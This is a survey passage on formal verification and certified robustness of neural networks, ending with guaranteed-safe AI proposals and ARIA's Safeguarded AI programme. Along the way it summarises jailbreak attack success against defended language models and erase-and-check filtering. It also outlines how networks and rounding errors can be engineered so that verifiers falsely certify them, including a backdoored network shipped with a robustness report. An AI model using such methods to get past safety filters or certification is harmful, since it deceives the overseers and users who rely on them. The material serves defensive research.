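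The benchmark comes from work by Marco Casadio and colleagues, who call the main difficulty the embedding gap. They draw boxes around the embeddings of a sentence and altered versions of it. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so a few dozen sentences leave almost all of it empty. A proof can fail because of a point in the box that no sentence produces. It can also succeed while a paraphrase lies outside the box, where the classifier may misclassify it. Shrinking the box makes the first problem less likely but the second more likely.

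Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model. They argue that "harmful behaviour" has no natural specification over text and that small balls around an input are not meaningful there. They instead define a convex harmful region in the classifier's internal space and verify the classifier over that region. This gives the verifier a precise property to check, but does not cover harmful text whose representation falls outside the region.

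### Contexts of any length

Most verifiers for text assume an input of fixed length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied recurrent models such as Mamba, which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case each number h in the state changes as

h → ah + u

where a, between 0 and 1, determines how much the model retains, and u is the new information. Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and u between 0.9 and 1.1 at every step. If h is anywhere from 0 to 2.75, the next value is at least 0.9 and at most 0.6 × 2.75 + 1.1 = 2.75. A state that starts at 0 therefore stays in that range however many tokens follow, and one calculation covers contexts of every length.

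The method fails for layers that rotate their state. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, every step shrinks the state's length by about 15% before adding an input of size at most ε. The true state never exceeds about 4.7ε, but the interval box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and its radius exceeds 22,000ε after 50 tokens. Replacing boxes with discs fixes this, because rotating a disc does not enlarge it.

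Xie and Alanwar trained networks with two layers of width 64 and certified them for documents preceded by a perturbed passage repeated any number of times. Networks based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent design, had certificates within a few percentage points of those for the document alone, with over 80% ordinary accuracy. With the same training, Mamba fell below 78% ordinary accuracy in two of three runs. Long memory was also hard to certify. On a separate memory task, the certificates held without much loss of memory only when the network could remember for no longer than twice the required span.

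### Adversarial training without proof

Developers of large models have mostly used robust optimisation without a verifier. The aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests even when an attacker rewrites them. Searching for harmful text is slow, since GCG, a standard attack, may test 512 candidate prompts at each of 500 steps. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead changed the embeddings directly:

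minimise over θ the largest loss on the safe response for embeddings e + δ with |δ| ≤ ε, plus the ordinary loss on harmless requests

A few gradient steps approximate the worst δ, as in PGD for images. The resulting embeddings need not match any text, but training on them still made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more robust to GCG and two other text attacks, none of which the training had used. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the model's internal activations. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) than training against GCG did, with far less computation.

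Later attacks showed the limits of these tests. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) had people attack several defended models, including one with latent adversarial training, in multi-turn conversations. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, whereas reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks on such defences were below 10%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

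This repeats the history of image defences, with an extra difficulty. Even solving the inner maximisation exactly would cover only a small ball around one prompt's embeddings, and a conversation of several turns lies outside it.

### Guarantees for filters and samples

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a guarantee without analysing the model. Suppose a safety filter flags a harmful prompt, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, …, 20 tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the harmful prompt without the added tokens, which the filter flags, so the method blocks the disguised prompt.

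With Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably caught 92% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and let through 94% of safe ones. Covering insertions anywhere in the prompt takes much more computation, with 166,751 versions to check for a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens. The extra checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. The guarantee does not cover a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form, and the filter has to catch each rewording of a request separately.

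Random sampling can also give an upper bound on how often a model fails, as it did for the drone checked against 100 past days. But the bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample, and an attacker's prompts do not come from that source. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), guarantees of these kinds cover wrappers, distributions or recorded behaviour, not the worst case of the transformer itself. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only some of their components.

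Probabilistic model checking can bound the probability that a model's complete output breaks a rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to a specialised GPT-2 model that converts the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. The model scored 100% on its test set, which doesn't show whether its outputs obey rules absent from the training data. The method builds a Markov chain covering part of the model's possible behaviour and checks it with PRISM. If the chain covers 97% of the probability and 1% of the total leads to a violation, the probability of a violation is between 1% and 4%. Exploring more branches narrows the range.

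### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

Knowledge of how a network works can also shorten a proof. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

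When the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, a network's exact accuracy can be found by running all 16.8 million inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. A shorter proof can use knowledge of how the network works, for example that it attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. The proof must also bound how far the real weights depart from this description. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits on accuracy, but a more faithful account of the mechanism tightened them. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. These may mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to add up their worst cases.

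*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit, the part of a network that performs one task, at the scale of GPT-2, using exact arithmetic over an explicit list of prompts. If each number entering the last layer can change by up to ε, the answer is robust exactly when its margin over each rival exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. This is the robust linear constraint from the first section, applied to the last layer's input, so it does not cover changes to the prompt.

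Researchers have also tried to prove that an interpretation holds beyond a single input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. They used polynomial zonotopes with the added constraint that softmax weights sum to 1. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 test sentences when each embedding value changed by up to 0.0005, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

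Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a model's layers and expose readable features, such as "mentions a pathogen". They proved limits on how much these networks can differ from GPT-2's layers, and certified training reduced the limit for one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms. The proofs treat each layer separately, starting from sets built around sampled internal values. To join the proofs for successive layers into one about the whole model, the sets for the layer with the 90% reduction would have to be about five times larger.

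### How far the proofs reach

The strongest results concern narrow properties of small models:

| Model | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional review classifier (Jia and colleagues) | Label survives every listed word substitution | 74.2% of 1,000 reviews |
| BERT-tiny, two layers (Zhang and colleagues) | Sentiment label survives small embedding changes | 95% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | Most likely next token stays ahead of 19 rivals | 45 of 50 inputs |
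| The same model | It stays ahead of the whole vocabulary | 20 of 50 inputs |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | Second-layer attention heads keep their main target | 41.1% |

The results below the first row are weaker than full proofs. Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the worst-case error. They also have a formula for a guaranteed limit, but that limit is looser.

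The perturbations are also very small. In the two output tests on GPT-2, each embedding value could change by up to 0.002. According to Zhang and colleagues' measurements, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The original sentence is therefore the only input in the set that anyone could type.

Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several continuations can be equally good, but even a better verifier could not prove that the token stays the same in any of the 21%, because it changes. Proving that a model refuses a dangerous request in any wording would require a much larger perturbation set and a specification that covers the whole reply instead of one token.

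Scale adds to the difficulty. Each test on GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes and covered only the second of its 24 layers. Attacks failed to change the attention heads' main target in 90.9% of cases, so the method may have missed more than half of the cases where the property was true.

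## When the verifier itself is wrong, from 2020

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for network weights, keeps about seven decimal digits, and near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. So 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, and (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while subtracting first, as in (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, gives 1.

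Suppose a network with one input x adds 10⁸, applies a ReLU, subtracts 10⁸ and then subtracts 0.5 to get its margin. For x between 0.9 and 1, the exact margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.4, so a verifier that assumes real arithmetic can correctly prove the whole range safe. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸, so the deployed network gets a margin of −0.5 and is wrong for every x in the range.

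Rounding can invalidate a guarantee by making the verifier's own calculations slightly wrong, or by making the network compute a different function from the one the verifier analysed. Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors.

### Searching for images where rounding matters

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They looked for images that were only just robust. Such images always exist if a continuous network is robust at some image of a class and doesn't give every image that label. The smallest margin in the perturbation set changes continuously from one image to another, so between a robust image and a misclassified one it must pass through values as close to zero as desired. The search had three steps:

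1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify's answer is about to change from "robust" to "not robust", and keep the last robust version.
2. Use the verifier to find the perturbation of that image with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of the perturbed image, and keep those that lower the margin the computer actually calculates.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five standard ways of computing a convolution. The table gives the number of images for which they found a misclassified input inside a set that MIPVerify had reported as safe:

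| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd (faster, less accurate) | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 false guarantees in 320 cases. The images were deliberately darkened to the edge of robustness, so the experiment doesn't show that a quarter of ordinary proofs are false. Errors this small are unlikely to invalidate a proof for an image with a large margin. The result matters more when an attacker can choose the image.

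Incomplete verifiers have some protection because their bounds are loose. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then got CROWN to produce a false proof by designing the network as well. In exact arithmetic, one neuron was always off and the other class scored higher by 0.0000001. Rounding errors turned the neuron on and changed the answer in all five implementations. The tiny margin looks suspicious, but multiplying the scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to between −2 and 2 makes them look normal.

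Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also built networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier computed. A supplier could use this method to sell a network with a backdoor (a hidden fault that a particular input triggers) together with a verifier's report that the network is robust.

Correcting the verifier's arithmetic doesn't remove this threat, because the order of operations can vary between machines. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that Szász and colleagues designed networks that mislead verifiers through the order of additions, mixed precision and other details of the software that runs the networks. The rounding network is likewise safe on a machine that cancels the two large numbers first and wrong on one that adds x first, even with identical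 weights.

### Lipschitz certificates and rounding

Rounding errors can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate, even though such certificates usually overstate a network's sensitivity. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) proved a certifier's code correct for real arithmetic. Murray tested this certifier by searching along the line between an image and a nearby misclassified one. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, he found pairs of inputs within a certified radius that the network classified differently.

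The radii were far too small to matter in practice with 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter with 16-bit formats, which save memory and time.

Murray then derived a certificate that accounts for rounding. Let D be a limit on the distance between the exact and the computed values after a given layer. The input is exact, so D starts at 0, and each layer changes it as follows:

D → αD + β

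Here α is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and β is the new rounding error the layer adds. With α = 2 and β = 0.000001 in every layer, D is 0.000001 after one layer, 0.000003 after two and 0.000255 after eight. The certificate requires, for every wrong class,

computed margin − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, E₁ limits the rounding error at the original image and E₂ limits it at any perturbed one. For the small network from the first section, the margin is 2.5 and L is 2. At ε = 1.24 this leaves 0.02, so the certificate survives a total rounding error of 0.001 but not one of 0.03. A separate check ensures that no number becomes too large for the format.

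The new certifier rejected every counterexample in a test with at least 30 for each of eight combinations of network and number format. It took about a millisecond per image, but it also rejected many images that the original had certified:

| Dataset | Radius | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% |
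| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The error limits assume that all rounding errors push in the worst direction, so the drop on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that rounding changes the answer for 27% of the images. For a sum of n products, the limits grow roughly in proportion to n. For a sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the relative error limit is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format float16 it exceeds 1, which doesn't rule out the computed sum being entirely wrong. Murray's method certified no test images in float16, although rounding does the most harm at low precision.

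Before deployment, a developer can tighten E₁ by running the network on the same image in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. With this method, 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images were both certified and correctly classified, compared with 35.95% under real arithmetic. Measurement can't replace E₂, because E₂ has to cover unseen inputs.

### Ordinary bugs

Some errors have little to do with rounding. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. To exploit the first, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported that 98.42% of test digits were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of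 the 10,000 digits.

The second fault made the certifier accept any output in which all the scores were equal, although a margin of zero should never pass. The third was a rounding fault that gave a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights.

They also found a weakness in the design. The certifier used power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector, and these estimates approach the true value from below. For a layer that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, the true value is 2, but the first estimate starting from (0.6, 0.8) is only about 1.44. Stopping early therefore makes the certifier underestimate the network's sensitivity and certify too large a radius.

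### Tests with known answers

Developers can test a verifier on problems whose answers they already know. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino designed for the annual verification competition, starts with 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. It turns each formula into a network and a specification, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness, so developers know the correct answer in advance.

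SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains properties that look true but have counterexamples deliberately hidden where standard attacks rarely find them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples among the benchmark's 60 problems, Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none.

Ladner and colleagues list the answers that lost points in the competition's main track:

| Verifier | Penalised answers | Where most of them occurred |
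|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many were false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains much of its total.

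A low error count is also weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the organisers recorded two errors and counted 204 of its proofs as correct. They did not use the designers' known answers to settle disputes in 2026, though they plan to explore doing so.

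### When a counterexample counts

Rounding complicates checking a counterexample, even though the check only requires running the network on it. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to exceed the specification's limits slightly. Suppose a network outputs its input x, the specification limits x to between 0 and 1, and a counterexample is any allowed x that gives an output above 1. None exists, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 would pass as one. The organisers could therefore have had to accept both a proof and a refutation of the same property.

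Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts as evidence against any tool that reported a proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use its counterexample to penalise other tools.

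This prevents the tolerance from changing the verification problem, but the reference program also rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

### Rounding outwards

Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger perturbation set than the claim requires, for example ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim, because an attacker can scale a network's weights until rounding errors exceed any fixed allowance. Exact fractions would avoid rounding errors in the verifier only if the whole calculation used them, and even then the proof would cover only a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

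Outward rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. In the rounding network, 10⁸ + x then lies between 10⁸ and 10⁸ + 8, and the margin lies between −0.5 and 7.5. Because the margin could be negative, the proof fails, as it should for a 32-bit machine.

But verifiers often merge a neuron that is always on with the next layer to save time. In this example, merging cancels the two large numbers before x is added, and the verifier then proves a margin of almost 0.4, even with outward rounding. The proof holds for real numbers but not for a machine that adds x first. Murray distinguishes between existing tools in the same way. PyRAT protects its own calculations from rounding errors, but its guarantee applies to the real-number network. The verifiers DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for rounding in the network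 itself. Users of any of these tools still have to trust the verifier's code, and a guarantee about the deployed network also requires the machine to compute the way the verifier assumes.

A network can also be designed so that rounding errors disappear. If all its activations and weights are multiples of 0.1, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.01. Rounding to the nearest such multiple then recovers the exact result on any hardware, as long as the machine's error stays below 0.005. The user still has to trust that limit. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, called quantisation, but note that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks robustly.

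### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the small network, when both neurons are on, a counterexample would need 2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0, while the box requires x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first gives 2.5 ≤ 2, a contradiction. The proof log needs only the multipliers, 1 and 2, and the checker repeats the addition in exact fractions. If rounding had produced 1.9 instead of 2, x₁ would not cancel and the checker would reject the entry. A fault in the search can then leave the verifier without a valid proof, but it cannot make the checker accept an invalid one.

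The full log also records how the verifier split the problem, so the checker can confirm that the cases cover the whole box. Isac and colleagues described such a system in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer followed with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

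The size of the log depends on the search. The small network needs three cases, but the largest quadrotor proof by Shi and colleagues involved 2.7 billion pieces. At 100 bytes per piece, its log would be 270 gigabytes, and the checker would have to process every entry.

The user must still trust the checker and the program that translated the network and specification into inequalities. If those inequalities describe real-number arithmetic, the log does not account for rounding on the deployed machine.

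### Certifiers with machine-checked code

Tobler and colleagues instead proved that the certifier itself is correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. Here, the specification requires every radius the program certifies to be valid.

The program first multiplies the layers' constants to get a Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores. The last factor in each product is the length of the difference between the two classes' final weights. After that, each certificate takes only a subtraction and a comparison per rival class. This simplicity made the proof feasible, since verifying a program typically takes about ten times as much work as writing it.

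All the calculations use exact fractions, but square roots are often irrational, so the program must round them up to stay sound. In the small network, replacing √2 with 1.4143 raises the Lipschitz constant from 2 to about 2.0002 and lowers the certified radius from 1.25 to about 1.2498.

The proof rules out all three faults in the earlier certifier, but Murray's counterexamples still defeat the verified certifier because its specification describes a network that computes with real numbers rather than floating-point numbers. Users must also trust Dafny, its compiler and the hardware.

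Murray's extension includes rounding in the theorem. He developed the proofs with ChatGPT, then used Claude Code to write about 9,000 lines for the proof checker Rocq. Rocq checks each step whoever wrote it, so errors by the AI systems cannot make an invalid proof pass. The AI systems could still have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement, and Murray needed many rounds of auditing to make the definitions match what he meant. The theorem assumes some standard facts about matrices and covers fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding rules. The Python program that issues the certificates is not verified, so users must rely on Murray's audit and tests of that code.

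## Stating what to prove about a whole AI system, from 2016

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its specification expresses what people wanted. Engineers can usually write down what a chip or a sorting routine should do, but specifying systems that learn is harder. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry named specification as one of the main obstacles to verifying such systems, along with modelling their environment. One of their examples was a network that detects obstacles for a car's emergency brakes, which is hard to specify because nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". They suggested specifying what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and working out from that what the network has to get right.

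Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to brake and covers another 10 before the brakes take hold. It must then detect a pedestrian standing in the road from at least 35 metres away. If the network can recognise people from 60 metres and receives ten images a second, it gets 13 images of the pedestrian, one every 2 metres from 60 down to 36. The car stops in time unless the network misses the pedestrian in all 13. This requirement is much weaker than being right about every image, and it is the one that matters for the pedestrian. A second requirement would have to limit how often the car brakes for shadows.

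### What a pixel box misses

Most of the image proofs described so far let every pixel value change by up to ε, as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". The resulting box of allowed images leaves out some images that do look the same. Brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the full range changes every value by about 25/255, three times the usual limit of 8/255, but the picture is plainly the same. Moving an image of fine black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn every black pixel white and every white pixel black, and a box large enough to include that change includes every possible image.

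The box can also be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misjudged some attacked images at 8/255 because the images no longer looked like their original class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, 2024) examines how an overly large box affects certified training. A Bayes error is one that no classifier can avoid, because the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring the same answer across a whole box adds more of these errors near the boundary between classes.

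A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose inputs from 0 to 1 belong to class A, inputs from 1 to 2 belong to class B, and all are equally likely. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right. But if the answer must also stay the same when the input moves by up to 0.1, inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 fail, because the perturbation set around each of them crosses the switch. These are a tenth of all inputs, and moving the switch doesn't help, so certified accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If the classes had a gap of 0.2 between them, 100% would be possible.

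Zhang and Sun estimated an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. The best certified training result they cited was 62.84%, at ε = 2/255. The bound is not firm, because it depends on an estimate of how images of each class are distributed. The smoothed classifier of Salman and colleagues already slightly exceeds it, certifying 68.2% of images at a radius that covers the whole 2/255 box.

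### Rotations, learned changes and altered training data

A better perturbation set describes the change people have in mind. All rotations of a photograph by up to 10 degrees depend on a single number, the angle, however many pixels the photograph has. The difficulty is passing that set to a verifier without losing its shape. Suppose a bright spot moves from one pixel to its neighbour as the angle t goes from 0 to 10, so that

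v₁ = 0.2 + 0.06t and v₂ = 0.8 − 0.06t

The two values always add up to 1. The smallest box around them lets each range from 0.2 to 0.8 independently, so their sum could be anything from 0.4 to 1.6. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mislav Balunović and colleagues (2019) instead bounded each pixel by linear functions of the angle and any other parameters of the change, which keeps most of the connection between pixel values. The verifier can also split the range of angles, as it does with the ranges of a controller's few state variables.

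No formula describes how fog, or a different hospital's scanner, changes an image. Haoze Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a generator network to imitate such changes from examples. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers z, and outputs an altered image. It is joined to the classifier to form one larger network, and the verifier checks that the label stays the same for every z in a box. The proof covers every change the generator can produce, but only data can show how well those changes match real ones. This approach moves part of the specification into a second trained network, which may have its own faults.

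The perturbation set can also include changes to the training data, which matters when an attacker may have supplied some of it. Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz (2024) developed BiCert, which computes a set containing every network that training on altered data could have produced. If all the networks in that set give a test image the same label, the attacker cannot have changed that label.

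Intervals work badly here, because training uses the same weight over and over. Take a model with one weight w, which learns the average of its data by repeating the step

w → w − 0.1(w − y)

Suppose an attacker can set each data value y anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and each training step replaces the weight w with w − 0.1(w − y). This equals 0.9w + 0.1y, so the range of possible weights never becomes wider than 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w in the first formula as independent. It multiplies the width by 1.1 at every step and adds 0.02, so after 50 steps the range is more than 23 wide. Earlier methods had this fault, and their limits on the weights could only grow. BiCert bounds each whole step with a mixed-integer programme that may multiply two unknowns, then encloses the result in a simpler convex set before the next step, so the limits can shrink again. Solving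 such programmes throughout training takes a lot of computation, so the method suits small models.

### From a network to the program around it

A proof about a network becomes useful when someone can combine it with a proof about the program that uses the network. Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues built Vehicle, a specification language, to make this possible. The user writes the network's property once, and Vehicle translates it into a loss for training, queries for a verifier, and a statement that a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs) such as Agda can use as an established fact.

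Their standard example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line and p₋ its distance one second earlier. A sensor gives readings s and s₋ of the two positions, each wrong by at most 0.25 metres. From these readings, a network chooses a change c in the car's sideways speed. The wind speed can change by at most 1 metre per second each second. The proof that the car stays on the road has four steps:

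1. **The network.** A verifier proves that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the quantity c + 2s − s₋ lies between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. **The motion.** In each second the car repeats its last sideways movement, p − p₋, plus the correction c and the change in the wind, d. The next position is therefore 2p − p₋ + c + d.
3. **The sensor.** Replacing the true positions with readings turns this into (c + 2s − s₋) + d, plus an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is thus within 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres of the centre, which is still on the road.
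4. **The repetition.** A car within 3 metres of the centre produces a reading within 3.25, so step 1 applies again a second later. If the car starts on the road with two such readings, it never leaves.

Only the first step concerns the network, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. The other three are short algebra, which a proof assistant checks. Neither tool could easily do the other's part. The same property can serve as a training loss, max(0, |c + 2s − s₋| − 1.25). A network that computed exactly s₋ − 2s would satisfy the property with a margin of 1.25.

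Translating between the two levels often introduces mistakes. The network may expect readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, for instance as (s + 4)/8. An error in that formula would give a valid proof about the wrong positions. In Vehicle, the rescaling is part of the specification, so the proof about metres and the query about rescaled numbers come from the same text.

Such chains can now include several networks, because version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the verification competition's specification language, lets one question refer to multiple networks. If a second network estimated the car's position from other sensors, one question could cover the estimator and the controller together.

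The conclusion depends on the assumptions about wind and sensors. If a gust can change the wind by 2 metres per second, the limit in step 3 becomes 4 metres. The proof then no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road, and no one could tell this from the network's certificate.

### Proposals for guaranteeing powerful AI

Some researchers want to extend this pattern from a car on a road to AI systems in general. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued that building AI to provably meet human-specified requirements is the only way to guarantee control over systems more capable than people, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. In their scheme, an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A small checker examines the proof, and hardware with its own proven properties runs only programs that pass.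 They expected AI to do most of the proving, and to extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is far easier to verify. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues show how hard that extraction is even for a one-layer transformer.

David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the programme a more general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system, in their terms, has three parts:

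- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it
- a **safety specification**, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model

They compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence.

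Nobody knows the correct world model, so the guarantee has to cover a set of them. Robust optimisation supplies the form:

the largest probability of harm under M, for all M in the set, is at most δ

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running an electricity grid, and the specification limits the daily risk of a blackout to 0.1%. Three models of the grid fit the data, and they give risks of 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.4%. If the planner considers them 90%, 9% and 1% likely, the average risk is about 0.03% and the plan passes. If the planner has no basis for those percentages, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the plan is judged by the worst model and fails. The robust Markov decision processes described earlier use the same kind of worst-case reasoning. Such reasoning rejects every plan if the set includes every conceivable model, because for any plan there will be a model in which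 it leads to disaster.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such tools is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The first strand would develop languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would adapt machine learning to use them, and the third would apply the results to real physical systems.

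Much of that plan has changed. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning strand because general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the needed skills without special funding. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools instead. The agency then replaced a planned round of physical applications with work on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

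Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software, hardware and control systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere" rather than "Mathematics for Safe AI".

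A funding call that closed in July 2026 covered both building verified security-critical components and attacking them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the resulting projects. Keystone's researchers, with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, are building software with machine-checked guarantees for serving language models to users. They want to rule out failures that let an attacker shut the service down or that leak one customer's queries to another on the same graphics processor.

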